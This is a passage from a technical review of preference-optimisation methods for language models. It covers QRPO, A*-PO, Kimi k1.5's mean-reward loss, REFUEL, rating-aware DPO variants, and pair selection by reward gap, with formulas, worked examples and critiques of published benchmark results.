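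Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference policy's completions that score no higher. For continuous rewards, the quantiles of those completions are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The partition function is then the integral of exp(q/β) from 0 to 1, which gives

Z = β·(e^(1/β) − 1)

loss = (q − β·log Z − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²

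At β = 0.1, β·log Z is 0.77, so the loss raises a completion's probability only if the completion scores above 77% of the reference policy's completions. The best completion becomes about 10 times as likely as under the reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues describe the resulting policy as roughly equivalent to generating 1/β + 1 completions (here 11) and keeping the best.

Wu and colleagues derived the same Z for strictly ordered completions, with η = 1/β. If a judge always prefers the completion with the higher reward, a completion's win rate against the reference policy is its quantile. QRPO is therefore close to SPPO with such a judge, a fixed anchor and the correct partition function.

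The quantile also removes the size of the reward gap. A, B and C have quantiles of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so A leads B by as much as B leads C, and lowering C's reward to −10 would not change these values. With more completions, the gap between two quantiles measures the share of reference completions that score between them. QRPO therefore avoids the problem that distillation has with the reward model's scale, because applying an increasing function to the rewards leaves the quantiles unchanged.

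In the experiments where REBEL mostly trailed DPO, QRPO did better than both. On the Llama model, QRPO's length-adjusted win rates were 50.6% on Magpie-Air and 49.8% on UltraFeedback, 2.9 and 10.4 points above DPO. SimPO, which like DPO uses only the order of the preferences, came closer, with 49.2% and 47.0%. On Mistral, QRPO scored 44.4% and 38.8%, within half a point of SimPO. On the LeetCode problems, QRPO raised the average pass rate to 32.7%, 2.5 points above DPO, while SimPO reached only 22.3%.

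These gains probably don't come from precise information about quality. QRPO estimates each quantile from reference completions that it generates and scores before training, and on Magpie-Air the chosen models used only one per prompt. The estimated quantile is 1 if the training completion scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, so the best Llama model learned from a yes-or-no comparison. On UltraFeedback there were three reference completions, so the estimate could take four values. The average of many such comparisons is still the true quantile, so a policy could recover some of the missing detail from similar prompts, as DPO can from single labels.

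Using more reference completions helped when the training completions came from the starting model. It made little difference when a stronger model wrote them, because they usually scored above all the reference completions.

### A\*-PO: an estimate made before training

Estimating Z is easier when rewards are only 0 or 1, as they are for mathematics problems with a known answer. Brantley and colleagues do this in A\*-PO. For each prompt, they draw N completions from the reference policy and compute

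V(x) = β·log[average of exp(r/β)]

This is an estimate of β·log Z(x), the highest possible value of expected reward minus the KL penalty. Training then draws one completion per prompt from the current policy and minimises

loss = (β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − (r(x,y) − V(x)))²

If V(x) is exact, the RLHF optimum has zero loss on completions from any source. Brantley and colleagues prove that the method can reach a near-optimal policy with a manageable number of samples if the starting model has some minimum chance of solving each problem.

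The model's chance of solving a problem also affects the estimate of V(x). Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and β is 0.1. The correct V(x) is 0.77, but with eight samples, all the answers are wrong in 43% of cases, and the estimate is then zero. If β is ½, the correct value is only 0.25, so an estimate of zero is a smaller error. Brantley and colleagues used eight samples and β = ½ for the estimate, and suggest that developers can drop problems on which every sample fails.

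But they trained with β = 0.001, so V(x) was not the optimal value for the loss they minimised. In the problem above, the target log-ratio for a correct answer would be about 750, but the correct answers together can become at most 10 times as likely, which is a log-ratio of 2.3. As with SPPO, the loss acts mainly as a policy gradient, with V(x) as a separate baseline for each prompt.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, A\*-PO answered 76.2% of MATH500 problems correctly, 1.6 points more than REBEL, in three-quarters of the time. It also stayed closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.078 versus REBEL's 0.124. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and on the two smaller models A\*-PO finished slightly behind the best baseline. Its advantage in memory use is clearer, because processing one completion at a time cut peak memory by more than a fifth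 compared with REBEL. In the long-context test that REBEL could not run, A\*-PO averaged 21.6% on four competition sets, compared with 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO.

None of the baselines was an order-only method, and because all the rewards were 0 or 1, these results have little bearing on whether the size of a reward difference matters.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) adapts the A\*-PO loss to completions from an older copy of the policy, and that copy is also the anchor. It estimates V(x) from groups of those completions, partly to avoid training a second network. DRO, an earlier method that Matrenok and colleagues discuss, trains a network to estimate V(x) alongside the policy.

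### Kimi k1.5: the mean reward as a substitute

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, use the same squared loss, with the current policy as the anchor. They give a sample estimate of β·log Z, then replace it with something simpler, the mean reward r̄ of the sampled completions:

loss = (β·log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − (r(x,y) − r̄))²

For A, B and C, the mean reward is 0.97, which is close to the correct β·log Z when β is 10 (1.06) but not when β is 1 (1.57). The mean is never above the correct value, so the targets are too high and usually can't all be met at once, as in the first row of the table above. At β = 1, the best fit gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.493, 0.463 and 0.044, while the exact update gives 0.512, 0.463 and 0.025. The log-ratio gap between A and B shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, and the gap between A and C from 3.0 to 2.4. Shifting every target by the same amount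 therefore distorts the fitted gaps, because the probabilities have to add up to one. NVIDIA's sqloo avoids this by subtracting the other completions' average log-ratio as well as their average reward.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that the exact minimiser of the mean-reward loss maximises expected reward minus the usual KL penalty and a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which is the average squared change in a completion's probability relative to its old value. The second penalty limits the policy's change most when the mean reward is low. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the exact update would raise that to 99.96% in one round, while the mean-reward loss would raise it to 75%. If the model already solves the problem half the time, both updates take it above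 99%.

Xu and colleagues argue that this caution is useful because training uses only a few samples per prompt. An estimate of log Z depends heavily on whether those samples include a correct answer, while the mean reward changes much less. They report that the mean-reward loss was more stable than GRPO and performed better on mathematical reasoning. GRPO also uses the size of the rewards, so this comparison, too, lacks a baseline that uses only their order.

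### REFUEL: keeping pairs in conversations

Estimating log Z is harder in a conversation because each point at which the model replies has its own partition function. REFUEL, the extension of REBEL in *Regressing the Relative Future*, keeps pairs partly for this reason. The current policy generates a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two alternative replies, and continues the conversation from each one to the end. A reward model scores both conversations, and REFUEL fits h/η for the two replies to the difference between the scores. The partition function cancels because the replies share the same history. The target also includes the later effects of each reply, but it is noisy because each reply is continued only once. Since the policy also generates the earlier turns, it trains on histories like those that occur in use, which a fixed set of conversations cannot guarantee.

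## Human and AI ratings as a source of gap information

Some preference datasets record how much better the preferred response was. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's scores for each completion. DPO and IPO discard this information, but either loss can use it with a small change.

### Offsets

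Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number Δ from the implicit reward gap:

loss = −log σ(β·h(y_w,y_l) − Δ), with Δ = α·f(winner's score − loser's score)

Here f is an increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 0, this method (ODPO) is the same as DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) notes that SimPO's loss has the same form, but with a constant offset.

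The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each completion's reward and choosing the completion with the higher total. If β·h is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, then σ(β·h) is the probability that the winner has the higher total, and σ(β·h − Δ) is the probability that its total is higher by more than Δ. ODPO trains the policy to increase the second probability.

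In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used α = 1 and the natural logarithm for f. If g is the score gap, the loss becomes log(1 + g·e^(−β·h)), and the weight on a pair at the start of training is β·g/(1 + g). With β = 1 and scores equal to the true rewards, the weight is 0.09 for A over B and 0.75 for A over C, compared with 0.5 for both under DPO. The gap for A over B is below 1, so its logarithm is negative, and the resulting offset of −2.3 lowers the weight on that pair. But neither pair has a finite target, because the loss keeps falling as h grows.

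Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They ran DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β and looked for the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. ODPO produced all of these models with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. The classifier's rewards were at most 0.5 for negative reviews and at least 1.5 for positive ones. Pairs of reviews with the same sentiment therefore started with a weight below β/3, so ODPO concentrated on pairs with opposite sentiments. Without the logarithm, the models reached the same reward at a KL divergence of about 1 instead of 0.4.

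In a test on toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched ODPO.

The only test with human ratings used Reddit summaries scored from 1 to 7. When the preferred summary scored one point higher, the offset was zero, so ODPO treated the pair exactly as DPO does. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts per temperature, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so only the 62% result is clearly different from an even split.

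Raw rating differences may not be the best margins. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead infers margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. With a small dataset, this method beat DPO using UltraFeedback's rating margins by 17 percentage points.

### Soft labels

A soft label p̂, the estimated probability that annotators prefer the winner, can come from a vote among several annotators or from a score gap. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses it to blend the two completions. The method replaces the winner's probability in the DPO loss with π(y_w|x)^p̂ · π(y_l|x)^(1−p̂), and the loser's with the same expression with the exponents swapped. Ignoring normalising constants, this multiplies h by 2p̂ − 1:

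loss = −log σ(β·(2p̂ − 1)·h)

For A over B, p̂ is 52.5% and the multiplier is 0.05. For A over C, p̂ is 95.3% and the multiplier is 0.91. At β = 1, geometric averaging (GDPO) starts with pushes of 0.025 and 0.453, the same as the Bernoulli KL loss in NVIDIA's comparison, which also uses soft labels. The KL loss stops pushing when β·h reaches 0.1 for A over B and 3.0 for A over C. At those values, GDPO still pushes with strengths of 0.025 and 0.056, so it separates A and B slowly but has no target that would keep them close.

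The researchers consider this an advantage. They argue that a loss with a finite target makes unnecessary updates when two answers are equally good, because it forces their probabilities into balance. They also tested the losses on a problem with 100 actions, where the training data peaked among low-reward actions. The finite-target loss recovered the preferences accurately, but its policy still favoured the low-reward peak. DPO and GDPO moved probability to better actions.

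This is weak evidence against finite targets. The researchers computed each policy by multiplying the data distribution by the exponential of the learned reward, which is the RLHF optimum at β = 1. With an accurate reward, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the low-reward peak. A smaller β would also have moved the policy to better actions, without exaggerating the reward gaps.

In language-model experiments with soft labels from Google's PaLM 2-L, GDPO outperformed training on binary labels, especially when most labels had moderate confidence. The researchers used a larger β for GDPO than for DPO, which restores the push on clear wins while leaving close pairs with little influence. Their version of IPO also reduces the influence of close pairs. It keeps IPO's target but multiplies each pair's loss by (2p̂ − 1)², so A over C counts about 330 times as much as A over B.

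### RDPO, RIPO and ML-RDPO

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, treat ratings as a second source of evidence about the reward. Their first method, RDPO, adds the rating r̂ to the hidden reward r that explains the labels, and maximises

average of [r(x,y) + (β/β₁)·r̂(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. At the optimum, β·h equals the gap in r plus β/β₁ times the rating gap. Solving for the gap in r and putting it into the loss for a reward model gives

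loss = −log σ(β·h − (β/β₁)·rating gap)

This is the ODPO loss with α = β/β₁ and the score gap in place of its logarithm. Viano and colleagues derived it differently and did not use ODPO as a baseline.

RDPO adds the ratings to the information already in the labels, so it counts the reward gap twice when the ratings are accurate. With unlimited labels, accurate ratings and β = β₁ = 1, the target for β·h is 0.2 for A over B and 6.0 for A over C. The resulting policy is the RLHF optimum at β = ½. With one label per pair, both targets are still infinite.

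RIPO makes the same change to IPO:

loss = (β·h − (β/β₁)·rating gap − ½)²

Removing the ½ and setting β = β₁ gives Fisch and colleagues' distillation loss. The label therefore adds the same bonus to every winner's target, regardless of the rating gap.

ML-RDPO instead assumes that each rating gap equals the true reward gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V, and that this noise is independent of the label. The likelihood of the data is then the product of a label term and a rating term, and its negative logarithm gives

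loss = −log σ(β·h) + (rating gap − β·h)²/(2V)

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distillation loss, weighted by confidence in the ratings. The developer can leave out the second term for pairs that have no ratings. RDPO would first need a separate model to estimate the missing ratings.

The table compares the losses for one label per pair, with accurate ratings and β, β₁ and V all equal to 1.

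| Loss | First push, A over B | First push, A over C | Target for β·h, A over B | Target for β·h, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | ∞ | ∞ |
| ODPO, logarithmic offset | 0.09 | 0.75 | ∞ | ∞ |
| GDPO | 0.025 | 0.453 | ∞ | ∞ |
| RDPO | 0.525 | 0.953 | ∞ | ∞ |
| RIPO | 1.2 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| ML-RDPO | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.48 | 3.05 |

RDPO pushes A and B apart slightly harder than DPO does, so it does not protect near-ties. It mainly keeps pushing responses apart for longer when one wins by a wide margin. When h for A over C reaches 3.0, the push is still 0.5, compared with 0.047 under DPO.

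### What the guarantees depend on

Viano and colleagues bound how far RDPO's policy falls short of the best policy, measured by expected reward minus a KL penalty:

shortfall ≤ O( √( C · min{E_DPO, E_rating} ) )

C measures how well the data cover the policies under consideration, and E_rating is the mean squared error of the rating gaps. E_DPO, an error bound for learning from labels alone, is proportional to R²·e^(4R)/N, where R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of labels. Increasing R from 3 to 4 multiplies the number of labels needed for the same bound by about 97. The bound has an exponential term because labels carry little information about the size of a large reward gap, which a rating measures directly.

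Unlike E_DPO, E_rating does not shrink as the dataset grows, so ratings stop improving the bound once there are enough labels. E_rating also includes errors of scale, so it can be large even when the relative spacing of the ratings is perfect.

If the ratings are poor, the bound is no worse than DPO's only if the developer sets β₁ = β·E_rating/E_DPO, and E_rating is unknown in practice. The bound also uses a KL penalty of β·β₁/(β + β₁), which is weaker than β. It limits the policy to implicit rewards within a fixed range of the offset, which rules out the infinite target. Ordinary RDPO training does not enforce this limit, and adding a penalty to encourage it made little difference in experiments.

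When ratings are accurate, the corresponding squared error for ML-RDPO shrinks in proportion to (R² + V)/N, with no exponential factor. The same proof gives this rate for distillation, so the theory explains why ratings could help but not why a developer should combine them with labels.

### Results on three starting models

Viano and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback. The table shows each method's percentage win rate against the starting checkpoint, averaged over the three models. The paper gives these averages only in a chart.

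| Method | Information used | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Order | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| IPO | Order | 58.3 | 75.7 |
| SimPO | Order | 52.3 | 63.6 |
| Distillation | Ratings | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| RPO | Both | 61.9 | 68.6 |
| MaPPO | Both | 63.5 | 76.1 |
| RIPO | Both | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| ML-RDPO | Both | 65.2 | 78.0 |
| RDPO | Both | 68.7 | 79.4 |

RDPO beat DPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 8.1 on Arena Hard. The same ratings made little difference to IPO, with RIPO scoring 1.8 points higher than IPO on AlpacaEval and 1.0 lower on Arena Hard. RPO scored below DPO on both benchmarks, but the formula given for it reverses the two distributions in NVIDIA's KL divergence, so it may not be quite the same loss as NVIDIA's.

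In a separate comparison against GPT-4's answers, RDPO scored highest in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, ML-RDPO in two, and RPO in one. The benefit was clearer on SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, although RPO and RIPO beat RDPO on the smallest model.

The choice of settings favoured the new methods. Viano and colleagues tried five values each of β₁ and V on Zephyr and chose those with the best AlpacaEval win rate, a result that is also included in the averages above. They kept β at 0.1 for most methods, including RDPO, and set RDPO's β₁ to 0.1 as well. If the ratings were accurate and in units of reward, these settings would give the same optimum as β = 0.05. A DPO run with a smaller β would have shown how much of RDPO's lead came from a weaker KL penalty.

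The search also suggests that the DPO baseline may have been weak on Zephyr. RDPO approaches DPO as β₁ grows, and ML-RDPO does as V grows. At the largest values tested, β₁ = 1 and V = 1, they scored only 11.7% and 2.4%, below the starting model's 15.1%, while both scored about 23.4% at their best settings. The paper describes these scores as win rates against the starting model, but a model should score about 50% against itself, so the opponent was probably GPT-4.

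At the chosen V of 0.01, ML-RDPO's targets in the example above are 0.105 and 3.0005, almost the same as distillation's. Its lead of 3 to 4 points over distillation therefore probably comes more from training than from the label term. Distillation used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of ML-RDPO's.

In UltraFeedback, the completion with the higher score is the winner, so the labels add little to the ratings. This also breaks ML-RDPO's assumption that the label and the rating error are independent. A dataset with human labels and separate ratings would be a better test of combining the two.

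### When the ratings are wrong

To test RDPO's robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the winner's and loser's scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs while leaving the labels unchanged. With β₁ = 1/40, Llama's performance fell quickly as the share of swaps grew, but with β₁ = 1/10 it barely changed. When they added random noise to the ratings, the two settings performed similarly at low noise, but β₁ = 1/10 did better at high noise.

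RDPO's loss limits the damage from swapped ratings because the label still determines the direction of training. If β = β₁ = 1 and the ratings of A and C are swapped, the initial push towards A over C falls from 0.953 to 0.047 but still favours A. Distillation would instead aim for h = −3.0 and make C more likely than A.

The result also raises doubts about the source of RDPO's lead. If performance barely changes when 30% of the gaps have the wrong sign, individual ratings may matter less than requiring wider gaps in general. Giving every pair the same offset, equal to the average, would test this, but the experiments do not include that control.

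ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral when only half the pairs had ratings. Developers may therefore benefit from ratings even if they rate only part of a dataset, although this test covered only one model.

### Choosing pairs by their gaps

Researchers can also use ratings to change the training data instead of the loss. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge's scores to the data, partly to keep the model from unlearning good answers, a problem that NVIDIA also attributed to DPO. A simpler approach is to leave out pairs whose ratings are close.

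Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested which reward gaps work best for DPO. They sampled 200 completions per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and selected seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings.

Training on pairs with small reward gaps gave poor results. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 48.2% when the preferred completion's reward was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected completion's was two below. The win rate was only 34.6% when the rejected completion's reward was instead one standard deviation above the mean. Those rejected completions were also much better, so the drop may come partly from training the model against good answers.

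Pairing the best and worst of the 200 completions gave the widest gap and the lowest training loss, but it scored about 3 points below the top-scoring pairing. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting. They recommend taking the winner from all the samples and the loser from a random five.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, which appears to be the opposite recommendation. But their gap is the labelled winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, according to a separate model that has already had preference training. They rank by the signed value, so −2 comes before 0, and 0 before 3. Their method therefore starts with the pairs in which the separate model gives the labelled loser the largest reward advantage over the winner, followed by pairs in which the two rewards are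 close.

In one experiment, a Llama 3.1 8B model was trained with DPO on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps from each of four datasets. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%, and higher than with the full dataset in three of four cases. Each difference from random selection is within the usual margin of error, although all four favor the smallest-gap pairs. On one dataset, even the random 10% beat the full set, so a small subset beating the full set is not strong evidence for the selection rule.

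Qi and colleagues justify the rule by noting that DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs with a small implicit reward gap. But that weight depends on the model being trained and is the same for every pair at the start of training, whereas they measure the gap with a different model.

The two findings do not necessarily conflict. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) argues that the most useful pairs have a large gap according to a reward model and a small implicit gap under the current policy, and it scores pairs by the difference between the two gaps. For A over C, that difference starts at 3.0 and falls to zero once the policy has learned the gap. For A over B, it never exceeds 0.1 unless the policy overshoots.

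This explanation fits Qi and colleagues' method less well, because the model that selects the pairs has already learned from preferences. If its implicit rewards are accurate, a gap near zero indicates a true near-tie like A and B, the kind of pair that Xiao and colleagues found unhelpful. If they are inaccurate, a small or negative gap could instead indicate a wrong label or a clear win that the model failed to learn. Scoring the selected pairs with a strong independent reward model would help to distinguish near-ties from these missed wins.
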